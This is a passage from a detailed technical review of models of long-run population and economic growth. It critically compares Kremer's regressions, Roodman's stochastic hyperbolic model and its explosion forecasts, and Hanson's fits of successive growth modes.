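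Population growth has fallen below the hyperbola since 2000, and Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. He argues that growth cannot keep accelerating once its timescale approaches a human lifetime. After the peak, his curve falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, but only because he chose a function that declines as fast as it rose. His calculation does not use birth or death rates. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

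The formula Yakovenko used can be derived from quite different assumptions. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives an equation of the same form, which is an approximation that holds while the feedback from population to growth is weak. The solution becomes hyperbolic only when the feedback is strong, where the approximation no longer holds. A good fit therefore does not identify the mechanism, and this derivation gives no reason to trust the curve near its singularity.

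### Why a close fit is weak evidence

All of these curves fit some stretch of the record well, but they disagree about where it leads:

| Fit | Period fitted | Date of infinity | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | 1 CE to 1950s | 2026 | 1.01 |
| Johansen and Sornette, population, no waves | 1 CE to 1998 | 2078 | 0.53 |
| Johansen and Sornette, population, with waves | 1 CE to 1998 | 2056 | 0.7 |
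| Nielsen, output | 1000 to 1955 | 1972 | 1 (assumed) |
| Nielsen, population | 10,000 to 500 BCE | about 100 | 1 (assumed) |
| Yakovenko, population | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 | 0 rising towards 1 |
| Yakovenko, population | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 | close to 1 |

Part of the trouble is that levels are cumulative. The population in 1750 consists mostly of growth that had already happened by 1700, so a curve that is right in 1700 will be nearly right in 1750 even if its growth rate in between is wrong. The growth rates of Yakovenko's two curves differ by a factor of four when they cross, but fifty years later the populations differ by only 17 percent, less than HYDE's error range for 1700. Other researchers therefore plot growth rates directly.

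Errors in the estimates are also correlated, which a least-squares fit ignores. A compiler who sets one ancient figure too high will usually set its neighbours too high. Johansen and Sornette conceded that the population statistics for past centuries all come from some kind of regression model. If compilers drew a smooth curve to fill the gaps, another smooth curve will fit their figures closely. The deviation of only 7 percent in *Doomsday* may therefore be due more to the compilers' smoothing than to the actual path of population growth.

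The logarithmic plot against years remaining also hides sudden changes by compressing earlier periods. Hanson made one for world output with 2050 as the end date and got a reasonably straight line, with oscillations at the transitions between his growth modes. On that scale, the eighty years from 1760 to 1840 take up about two thirds of the width of 2000 to 2019, and the first thousand years after 10,000 BCE take up less than a fifth of it. An earlier end date would stretch the recent years further.

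The vertical scale also makes differences look smaller. A straight line on this plot from the first to the last figure in Roodman's output series has a B of about 0.55, close to his own estimate. The line gives an output of about $2,000 billion in 1820, while his series has $741 billion. Closing that gap would take about three centuries of growth at the average pace of 1500 to 1820. But the plot covers a 46,000-fold rise in output, so the gap takes up less than a tenth of its height.

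## Plotting the growth rate against the level of output

Because a curve can match the level of output while getting the growth rate badly wrong, several researchers have plotted the growth rate itself. They put the size of the economy or population on the horizontal axis and its growth rate on the vertical axis. Each point usually pairs the level at one date with average growth until the next date. The plot has no time axis, so researchers don't have to choose a singularity date.

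Taking logarithms of the hyperbolic equation gives

log(growth rate) = log s + B × log y

so if both axes are logarithmic, the slope of the line is the scale exponent. Exponential growth gives a flat line, because a larger economy grows no faster than a small one. Hyperbolic growth gives a rising line. A few regimes give a staircase, with a flat step for each regime and a sharp rise between steps. If each new regime takes over gradually, as in Hanson's model, the corners of the steps are rounded.

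### Kremer's regression on population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applied this idea to 38 population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. His theory was that more people produce more inventions, which let the land support more people. It predicts a growth rate proportional to population, or B = 1. For each of the 37 intervals between estimates, he compared average yearly growth with population at the start.

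A straight line fitted to these points had a slope of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The line passed almost exactly through the origin, as B = 1 requires. If technology had advanced at a steady pace unrelated to population, the line would have been flat and above zero. Population estimates by three other compilers gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, though the steepest came from only five intervals.

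Modern points dominate a regression like this. Every interval that began before 1 CE falls in the leftmost 4 percent of the plot and has growth of at most 0.14 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in the 1960s. Kremer therefore ran a second regression that gave more weight to longer intervals, in which random ups and downs should average out. The slope barely changed, at 0.504.

He argued that the ancient figures deserved this weight. The estimated growth rate between 300,000 and 25,000 BCE may be wrong by a large proportion, but the rate was so close to zero that the error is probably smaller in absolute terms than the error for 1600 to 1650. This is a fair defence of his regression, which used growth rates on an ordinary scale, but it does not apply to logarithmic plots, where proportional errors matter instead.

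Kremer estimated the exponent instead of assuming it. Weighting longer intervals more heavily, he found B = 1.03 (standard error 0.081) for the full series. Leaving out the last two intervals, in which falling birth rates had begun to slow population growth, raised the estimate to 1.22 (standard error 0.112). He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt", since quite different exponents fit almost as well.

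Without the weights, his table gives an exponent of 1.43 for the full series and 0.907 for the series excluding the last two intervals. These numbers look swapped. Growth fell in the last two intervals while population rose, so including them should lower the exponent.

Kremer also used a Chow test to look for breaks, comparing one equation for the whole period with separate equations before and after a chosen date. He found no break at 1800 in the full series, but one could appear there once he left out the last two intervals. He thought research might have become more productive around that time. This is a considerable concession to the regime reading, which predicts a lasting jump in growth at a given population.

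The errors in Kremer's weighted straight-line regression were also less random than a good fit requires. The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. For his regression it was 0.84, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between one error and the next. Growth therefore stayed above or below his line for several intervals at a time. He suggested that a break in 200 BCE might be responsible. Allowing for breaks in both 200 BCE and 1970 raised the statistic to 1.73, but an account that needs several breaks is no longer a single curve.

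### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Kremer's second test compares regions rather than growth rates over time. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If larger populations produce more inventions, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1492.

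The regions' levels of technology followed the order of their size. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia's people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and a way to make fire, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

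That calculation assumes size was the only systematic difference between the regions. A larger landmass also has more climates and more wild species to domesticate, so it could have pulled ahead even if its inhabitants were no more inventive as a group.

Kremer also tried to predict population densities. He assumed that every region started with 0.03 people per square kilometre and chose the strength of the population effect so that the Old World would reach its estimated density in 1500.

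| Region | Land (million km²) | Estimated people per km², 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's prediction works well for Australia and Tasmania, where it implies almost no growth in 11,500 years, but it is too low for the Americas by a factor of more than six. The model also requires a population effect more than six times as strong as the one in Kremer's regression over time. Kremer could reduce both problems by starting with 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

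The comparison is better evidence for a link between population and technology than for a smooth hyperbolic path, because a large population might also discover farming or reach the conditions for industry sooner, and then jump to a faster growth regime.

### Plots of doubling times

AI Impacts made a similar plot for output, showing doubling time against the logarithm of GWP. It used De Long's series without his adjustment for new goods and added a figure for 2013. Doubling times fell as output rose. Each time the world economy doubled, the yearly increase in output grew by a factor of 2.8 to 3.4, whereas under exponential growth it would have doubled. The growth rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 with each doubling, so B was between 0.5 and 0.75.

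AI Impacts also worked out when growth would have become infinite if it had followed this pattern from various dates:

- Growth between about 1 and 500 CE pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000.
- Growth between 500 and 1000 pointed to around 2100.
- Growth between 1300 and 1950 pointed to the later twentieth century.

These dates are close together given how far apart the starting points are. But nobody could have made the earlier forecasts at the time, because the exponent comes from the whole series, including modern growth.

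The plot leaves out periods in which output fell, which makes the pattern look cleaner than it was. De Long's method also adds some slope, because it assigns higher incomes to periods of fast population growth. This effect is probably small, since his incomes vary by less than a factor of two over the farming era before 1500, while population grew about a hundredfold.

In a post titled *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander also plotted doubling times, but against the number of years before 2020, with both axes logarithmic. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time is a fixed fraction of the time left before the singularity, so this plot shows a straight line if the singularity is in 2020. The doubling times followed an almost straight line towards the early twenty-first century until about 1960, when they stopped getting shorter.

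This version again depends on an arbitrary end date. If it were 2100 instead of 2020, the last decades would take up much less of the axis and the bend at 1960 would look milder. Alexander acknowledged that 2020 was arbitrary and added that the pattern looks similar with the logarithm of output on the horizontal axis. The graph with log output is the better one to rely on.

### How two flat steps produce a rising line

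A rising line through all the points does not show that growth accelerated within any era. Suppose an economy grows at 0.05 percent a year when its output is 1, 10 and 100, then enters a new regime and grows at 2 percent a year when its output is 200, 1,000 and 3,000. Growth is exponential within each regime, but an ordinary regression of the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithm of output gives a slope of about 0.56.

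| Output | Actual growth rate | Growth rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.33% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.49% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.20% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 2.23% |

This slope is close to published estimates such as Roodman's 0.55 only by coincidence, since it depends on the invented numbers. If the last three output levels were ten times as high, the slope would be about 0.45. But the example does show that one jump in growth between a small economy and a large one is enough to make B positive.

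The slope is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but that result is only evidence against growth being unrelated to output. The test does not compare hyperbolic growth with a jump between two constant growth rates. A check for correlated errors might also miss the problem. The fitted line is far too high just before the jump and far too low just after it, yet the Durbin–Watson statistic for these six points is about 2.3, which would not normally raise concern. Someone with only a few observations in each regime could easily mistake two constant growth rates for a rate that rises steadily with output.

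Garfinkel made this complaint about Kremer's main regressions, which he thought showed only that population growth had increased. Roodman considered this too harsh, because Kremer had also tested whether his errors behaved randomly. Almost any curve will fit if every discrepancy can be called an error, so a model needs assumptions about its errors. If a model predicts that growth stops in 1950 and population keeps climbing, all the later errors will have the same sign. Garfinkel replied that he had meant the regressions, not the stability tests. Roodman's general point is right, but Kremer's errors are correlated, which weakens the tests' support for his model.

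### Errors in the level and gaps between dates

Plots of growth against level have a further difficulty, because researchers calculate the growth rate from the same estimates that supply the level. Suppose the true population is 200 million at three dates spaced 200 years apart, but researchers estimate the middle figure at 170 million. Population then seems to shrink by 0.08 percent a year from a level of 200 million, and to grow by 0.08 percent a year from a level of 170 million. The error makes the smaller population appear to grow faster, even though true growth was zero throughout.

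Kremer pointed out that independent errors of this kind work against his theory, since they push the slope down. He was more worried about errors that reflect the compilers' own theories. He thought that if McEvedy and Jones had a theory, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would also count against a single curve. His argument is reasonable for the centuries with separate regional estimates. It helps less before 400 BCE, where, according to Garfinkel, the whole series rests on a single speculative paragraph.

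Uneven spacing between dates causes a different distortion. When growth is accelerating, the average growth rate over a long interval is higher than the rate at the start, but the plot pairs that average with the starting level. In Kremer's data, population grew at 0.58 percent a year from 1800 to 1850 and at 0.94 percent a year from 1800 to 1990. Both rates would be plotted against the 1800 population of 900 million, so the longer interval makes the same population seem to grow much faster.

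Kremer saw this effect when he kept only dates about 200 years apart, and the slope of his straight line rose from 0.52 to 1.11. He explained that, under his model, longer intervals should produce a steeper line. Mixing intervals of 10 years with intervals of thousands of years therefore makes the slope hard to interpret.

Roodman identified a related inconsistency in how Kremer treated random shocks. A shock in one decade changes population, which changes growth in the next decade. If growth over five years follows Kremer's equation with a simple random error, growth over ten years must follow a more complicated equation. Kremer used the same simple error for intervals of every length, which probably understates how often extreme outcomes occur.

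### Growth before 1700

Garfinkel repeated the regression on population estimates ending in 1700 to leave out the industrial era. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he reported a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, so the result does not rule out exponential growth before 1700.

Kremer's own table helps explain why. As population rose from 5 million to 50 million, its annual growth rate increased from 0.03 percent after 5000 BCE to 0.14 percent after 1000 BCE. The rate then fell to zero between 200 and 400 CE, when there were 190 million people, and didn't exceed its earlier peak until after 1000 CE. Hyperbolic growth could produce such a record only with large and lasting shocks.

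Kremer had anticipated the objection that his result came from the industrial era. He reported that in his weighted regression, the link between population and growth was statistically significant in every sample that started a million years ago and ended after 4000 BCE. But in the samples that end earliest, the comparison is mostly between foragers and the first farmers. The regime-shift view also predicts faster growth after farming began, so this result can't distinguish between the two views.

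Garfinkel's interval clearly excludes Kremer's estimates of 1.03 and 1.22. But as Roodman had objected, a single hyperbolic curve needs only a B above zero. The interval extends to about 0.5, which is Garfinkel's own threshold and not far from Roodman's estimate for output. The regression therefore counts against Kremer's strong version of the hypothesis but is consistent with both steady growth and a weaker acceleration. Garfinkel gave the result little weight because he had used a simple error term, the data were poor, and he doubted any finding about this period that depended on the choice of statistical model.

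They also wanted to use the data for different purposes. Garfinkel mainly wanted to know whether Kremer had explained the industrial revolution, and the real test of that is the centuries before it. Someone who only wants to extend the long-run trend forward has no reason to discard the later figures. Roodman thought the two aims were hard to separate, since a theory of growth usually implies a particular curve. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, called the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit for accelerating growth, and was far from confident about it.

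Christiano objected to the regression itself. Growth over short intervals is mostly noise in these data, so he preferred to compare averages over periods as long and as far apart as possible. He also wanted to test his forecasting rule directly by checking whether growth had sped up a few doublings after each date. Garfinkel preferred a regression that allows for both exponential and hyperbolic growth.

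Kremer calculated that population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. This doubling of the growth rate is only limited support for acceleration before industry, because population at the geometric midpoint of the second period was more than ten times as large as at that of the first. A hyperbola drawn through his figures for 10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 1600 has a B of only about 0.26.

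Even that modest acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE. Kremer used 170 million, but his appendix also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, with a midpoint of 300 million for that year. Using 300 million and keeping Kremer's figures for the other two dates, average growth is 0.043 percent a year before 1 CE and 0.037 percent afterwards, so the acceleration disappears and B falls slightly below zero.

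## A single-curve model with random shocks

Adding random errors to a fixed hyperbolic curve contradicts the equation that produced the curve. In the equation, growth depends on current output, so a shock should change later growth, but a fixed curve with random errors gives shocks no lasting effect. Suppose output follows a hyperbola with B = 0.55, and a plague halves output 1,000 years before the singularity. If the plague is only an error around the curve, output later returns to the curve and the date of the singularity doesn't change. Under the equation, the smaller economy should grow more slowly from then on, and the singularity should come about 1,460 years after the plague. An invention that doubled output at the same point would shorten the wait to about 680 years.

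Kremer's regression had a milder form of the same problem. Roodman built a stochastic model in which each shock affects all later growth, so the model predicts a range of possible histories instead of one path. The manuscript reached a preprint server only in May 2026, but it is not a new estimate, because Roodman dated it June 2020 and its data end in 2019.

Roodman wanted to challenge the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that forecasts improve when people also consider the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Roodman tried to estimate a base rate for changes in world growth with his model. He meant it to be weighed against the usual forecasts, not to replace them.

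### The equation and how to solve it

The model describes the change in output, dY, over a very short time, dt:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

- The term s × Y^(1+B) is growth from reinvested output. Dividing it by Y gives s × Y^B, the growth rate on an ordinary hyperbolic curve.
- The term δ × Y is a gain or loss at a constant percentage rate, whatever the size of the economy. A negative δ represents depreciation, as when tools wear out or people forget a skill.
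- dW is the random shock. Each shock is independent of all earlier ones, and their combined variance grows in proportion to the time that passes.
- The constant σ sets the overall size of the shocks, and the square root makes them larger in a larger economy.

The equation describes change over tiny steps, which can be added up to give the correct range of outcomes for an interval of any length. This matters because the first two dates in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

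If B is positive and δ is negative, there is a threshold level of output. Above it, reinvestment outweighs depreciation and output tends to grow faster and faster until it explodes. Below it, output tends to dwindle. A run of good or bad shocks can push an economy across the threshold.

Most equations of this kind have no exact solution. Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that his would have one. The method is to replace output with X = Y^(−B), the quantity that falls in a straight line to zero on a plain hyperbolic curve. In the full model, X follows

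dX = (b × X + c) × dt + √(2a × X) × dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B + 1)/2. The first part of c is the straight-line fall. The second is a correction for the shocks, which raise the average of X because X is a curved function of output.

The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and financial economists use a version of it called the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Its solution gives the probability distribution of output at a later date from a known starting level, and the probability that X will have reached zero by then, which means that output has become infinite. Roodman tried one version in which a path that reaches infinity stays there and another in which it immediately returns to finite output. The first version fitted better for every series.

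The solution works only because the same B governs both growth and the size of the shocks. Roodman acknowledges that this restriction could distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

He then estimated the constants by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded changes from each date to the next most probable. To check the method, he simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover it. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's type of regression. As he says, theory guarantees a result like this, because his own equation generated the test histories. The test shows that the method is precise if the model is right.

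### Four estimates from one series

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his output series, two starting in one million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For the years after 1950, he used either annual figures or one figure per decade plus 2019.

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Chance of no explosion, from 2019 | Chance of no explosion, from the start |
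|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million BCE | Annual | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 | 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 98% |
| One million BCE | Each decade | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | Each decade | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

He mildly prefers the last version, which has 36 dates and so 35 intervals between them. Annual figures may mix short-term ups and downs into the long-run pattern. If output tends to return to its trend after an unusually good year, high output will often come before slow growth. Since all the annual figures come from the large modern economy, this would make growth look less responsive to size and push B down. Both estimates with annual data are indeed lower.

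The earlier start causes a different problem. In the longest series with annual data, the threshold is $77 million, while output in one million BCE was only $50 million. Under the model, humanity therefore has a 98 percent chance of never taking off, and takeoff occurred in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that either takeoff was unlikely and people are around to study it only because it happened, or the model leaves out too much. He thinks the second is certainly true to some extent.

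He also doubts that the same constants can apply before and after the development of language, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and which let ideas spread much faster. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids this problem, but the reason for doing so is a small concession to the regime reading, because it implies that at least one event changed the growth process itself. The later start also leaves out nearly all of the foraging era, so the preferred fit does not test whether one curve can cover both foraging and farming.

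In the preferred fit, estimated depreciation is tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the model is close to a plain hyperbola with shocks. The shocks can still shift takeoff by thousands of years. Among 20 simulated histories that Roodman plotted from 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year from that starting point is 1527.

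Most of the actual series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Roodman calls this the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because he fitted the model to the same series and the simulated histories vary widely. A series could stay near the middle of that range even if it grew too fast for the model in one century and too slowly in the next.

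### Why the near-certainty depends on the model

In this model, the chance that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, far smaller than any real forecast could justify. It is so small because output can avoid exploding forever only by shrinking until depreciation exceeds reinvestment. In the preferred fit, this happens at about $69 million a year, which is roughly the output of 170,000 people living at subsistence and about a millionth of world output in 2019. If the equation is correct, random shocks will almost never cause such a fall before output explodes.

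The 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of no explosion assumes that the equation is right. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for random shocks and errors in the estimated constants, but not for uncertainty about the structure of the model. That uncertainty outweighs everything else in the calculation. Someone who is 90 percent confident in the model, and expects no explosion if it is wrong, should put the chance of no explosion at about 10 percent, and would do the same if the model's figure were 10⁻⁶.

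Roodman gives a 95 percent confidence range of plus or minus 16 years for the median explosion year of 2047. This range measures uncertainty about the median, not the spread of possible explosion dates. If his best estimates are exactly right, his formula puts 90 percent of explosions between about 2039 and 2059.

The forecast also starts from too high a growth rate, because the model predicts growth from the level of output alone, without using recent growth rates. At the 2019 level, the preferred estimates imply growth of about 7 percent a year, while his data show 2.9 percent for that year. This is why 2047 is earlier than the date of about 2060 that follows from the same exponent and the actual doubling between 2000 and 2019.

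Growth below the model's predictions also delays the projected explosion. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, he estimated B at 0.595 and the median explosion year at 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the projected explosion 16 years later.

### Where the predictions fail

If the model were right, each output figure would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution predicted from the figure before it. About a tenth of the figures would fall in the top tenth of their distributions, and a figure that was high in its distribution would not make the next one more likely to be high in its own.

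The preferred fit passes the test for an even spread, with a p-value of 0.49. But Roodman suspects it may pass only because it has so few observations, since both fits with annual data fail. All four fits fail the test for independence. In the preferred fit, a correlation this strong between neighbouring errors would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher in their predicted ranges, and from 1960 onward each figure is lower in its range than the one before.

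That test uses constants estimated from the whole series, including the industrial era. For a harder test, Roodman took each of the 14 dates from 1600 to 2019 and refitted the model using only earlier data. When he fitted it to data ending in 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates included the rapid growth before them. If the model were right, three or more consecutive dates out of 14 would be above the 90th percentile only about 1 percent of the time. Output at the last four dates, from 1990 to 2019, was at low percentiles.

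Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. The model probably makes recent slow growth look less unusual than it is, because its modern shocks are too large and widen the range of predictions. At the 2019 level of output, the preferred estimates imply that one year's shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percent of GWP. In his annual data since 1950, growth stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent.

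A jump to a new, steady growth rate would produce this sequence of errors. Just after the jump, growth would exceed the single curve's prediction. The predicted rate rises as the economy gets larger, so it would eventually overtake the actual rate. The errors are therefore evidence for a regime shift, although falling birth rates could explain the later shortfall without one.

The refitting test does not show whether growth accelerated in the millennia before about 1500. With so few ancient observations, the fitting procedure often fails and becomes stable only around 1500, so the test begins when the farming era was nearly over.

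### Population and income per person

Roodman also fitted the model to world population, average world income and income per person in France. He used France to represent the richest economies because its records go back unusually far. All these fits start in 10,000 BCE and use one figure per decade after 1950.

| Series | B | Median explosion year, from 10,000 BCE | Median explosion year, from 2019 |
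|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.552 | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.558 | 1831 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.699 | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| French income per person | 0.945 | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

The estimate of B from population data is about half of Kremer's 1.03, although much of the data is the same. The fall in birth rates since the 1960s delays the median explosion date to 2175.

The model does badly with income per person. Income barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, so reproducing the rise takes a large B. But with a large B, a slightly richer economy grows much faster, and chance gains in income soon set off an explosion. In both income series, the median simulated path explodes by 6600 BCE, before cities or writing existed.

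A model with only one variable cannot include the Malthusian process that held incomes down, because that process requires population and income to affect each other. Roodman had expected the model to suit income less well than total output, because societies reinvest total output rather than output per person.

The forecasts also contradict one another. If income per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would too, yet the median forecast for the explosion of GWP is 19 years later. The three curves were fitted separately and need not agree, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat any of the dates as a fact about the world economy.

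### What the statistical tests compare

Roodman tested his model against one in which output grows exponentially, with random shocks but no tendency for the growth rate to rise. He rejected this alternative in all four fits, with p-values below 0.001.

This result isn't evidence against a series of growth regimes. Under both readings, the growth rate changed over the period, and one jump between two constant rates is enough to make B positive. Roodman's test therefore shows that growth increased, but not whether it increased smoothly. He did not compare the two readings directly, which would mean giving a regime model the same kind of random shocks, fitting it to the same dates and checking whether it predicts the data better after a penalty for its extra constants.

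He also checked whether errors in the ancient data could have caused the result. Using HYDE's error range for each date, he first lowered every output figure, dividing it by 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in 1 CE and progressively less after that. In a second run, he raised every figure by the same factors. B changed from 0.552 to 0.492 in the first run and 0.616 in the second, and the median explosion year moved only to 2050 or 2043.

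The estimates are therefore fairly robust if scholars have consistently guessed too high or too low. But Roodman moved all of the early figures in the same direction, so he did not test the effect of an error at one date, or of errors in opposite directions. Such errors affect the pattern of growth before industrialization much more. In his series, output grew by 0.039 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.095 percent a year from then until 1700. Raising the figure for 1 CE by 75 percent and lowering the one for 1700 by 25 percent, both within HYDE's ranges, makes both rates about 0.045 percent and removes the acceleration within the farming era.

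Changing those two figures would probably not reduce the overall estimate of B to zero, because the contrast between farming and industrial growth would remain. Roodman also checks the data by switching to De Long's series, which moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022 when both series end in 2000.

### Explosion, collapse and instability

Roodman does not predict infinite output in 2047. He names several things the model ignores that would matter as growth accelerated. Innovations take time to spread, so growth cannot happen in infinitely many instantaneous steps. People also adjust how much they consume and invest when circumstances change, and production needs energy and natural resources. Delays alone would still allow output to become enormous, but resource limits could change the direction of the path.

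He shows this with a separate simulation of a growth model in which technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources all affect output. In the basic version, the stock of resources never changes, and the simulated economy barely grows for a long period, then explodes around 1800. In the modified version, resources renew by 0.1 percent a year, while each unit of output uses up 0.01 units of the stock. The stock therefore grows as long as output is less than a tenth of its size.

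For most of the simulation, the economy is small enough for resources to accumulate. The extra resources raise output, and the explosion begins about a thousand years earlier than before. Production then quickly comes to use resources faster than nature replaces them. Because the model multiplies its inputs, output falls towards zero as resources run out, however much technology and capital the economy has.

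Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. He chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The simulated economy also cannot respond to scarcity, for example by changing its energy source or cleaning its water. But the simulation does show that a model can reproduce long stasis followed by rapid acceleration without implying growth that continues to infinity. The impossible ending of the simplest hyperbolic model is therefore not enough reason to reject every model in which growth accelerates. We also cannot tell from the acceleration alone whether expansion or collapse comes next.

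His main conclusion is that output is unstable. If a larger economy grows faster, small differences widen instead of fading, so the range of possible futures is much wider than the usual forecast of steady growth suggests. In his view, output could explode, plunge or follow some more complicated path. This conclusion is easier to defend than a predicted date for an explosion, but it still depends on growth continuing to rise with the size of the economy, which the low values since 1990 call into question.

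Roodman allows that acceleration may come in bursts. He concedes that the model is not flexible enough to accommodate an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. He also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that the present slowdown could be permanent or a pause of about a century. On that view, growth would still speed up over thousands of years, but the smooth curve would poorly predict when the next acceleration begins.

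## Models built from a few growth regimes

Roodman compared his curve only with steady exponential growth. Testing whether a few regimes would fit better requires writing them as equations and fitting them to the data. Hanson did this in 2000, and Roodman calls the result "sui generis" in the literature.

The picture behind Hanson's model appeared earlier in Deevey's 1960 article, which plotted world population on logarithmic axes and showed three waves, one each for toolmaking, farming and industry. Taken together, the waves lie close to a straight line that reaches infinity around the present, so the same graph could have illustrated either a few growth regimes or a single hyperbolic curve.

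### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to 2000, most of them from De Long's series with its adjustment for new goods. In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson first modeled output as a sum of exponential terms, choosing their starting levels and growth rates to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The fit was visibly poor with three terms but good with four.

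He then tried a more flexible formula, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination of three terms, and preferred it. The table shows both sets of estimates.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest mode from | Doubling time, CES | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
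| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode in the plain sum has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thought it served only to make the change from farming to industry more gradual. A plain sum spreads a change between modes across about six doublings of the new mode, but growth rose more gradually than that in the historical record.

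The number of modes also varied between drafts. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, an online message, quotes a March 2000 draft in which Hanson fitted De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods. That fit had two modes before farming, with output doubling every 1,367,000 years in the first and every 130,000 years in the second.

### How substitution sets the pace of a transition

If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the CES formula is

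total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power *a* measures how far one mode can replace the other. When *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When *a* is very large, total output is close to the larger mode's output, so growth switches to the new mode's rate almost at once when the new mode overtakes the old. When *a* is below 1, the modes complement each other, and the slower one holds back total growth for a long time.

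The total growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, as in a plain sum, but the new mode's weight is now y^a / (x^a + y^a). If the old mode is barely growing, this weight rises from 10% to 90% as the new mode doubles about 6.3/a times.

Hanson estimated a power of 2.4 for the transition to farming, which implies that it took about 2.6 farming doublings, or 2,400 years. That is very short compared with the hunting era. For the transition to industry he estimated a power of 0.094, which implies about 67 industrial doublings of 6.3 years each, or some 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230. The transition to industry takes fewer years than the transition to farming, but it is far more gradual relative to the doubling time of the new mode.

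In Hanson's explanation, hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson still describes farming as a substitute for hunting and industry as a complement to farming.

In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial transition takes 430 years, and world growth rises continuously from about 1800 until well after 2200. Over the period with the best data, the main regime model therefore describes steady acceleration, as a hyperbolic curve does. A transition this long counts as a regime shift only if the industrial regime lasts much longer still.

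The names of the modes are also misleading. In the CES model, the "old" mode was still the larger one in 2000, although farming produced much less than half of world output that year. Hanson looked for things that were already growing at the industrial rate before industry mattered much, and found candidates in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

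### How much the estimates depend on weak data

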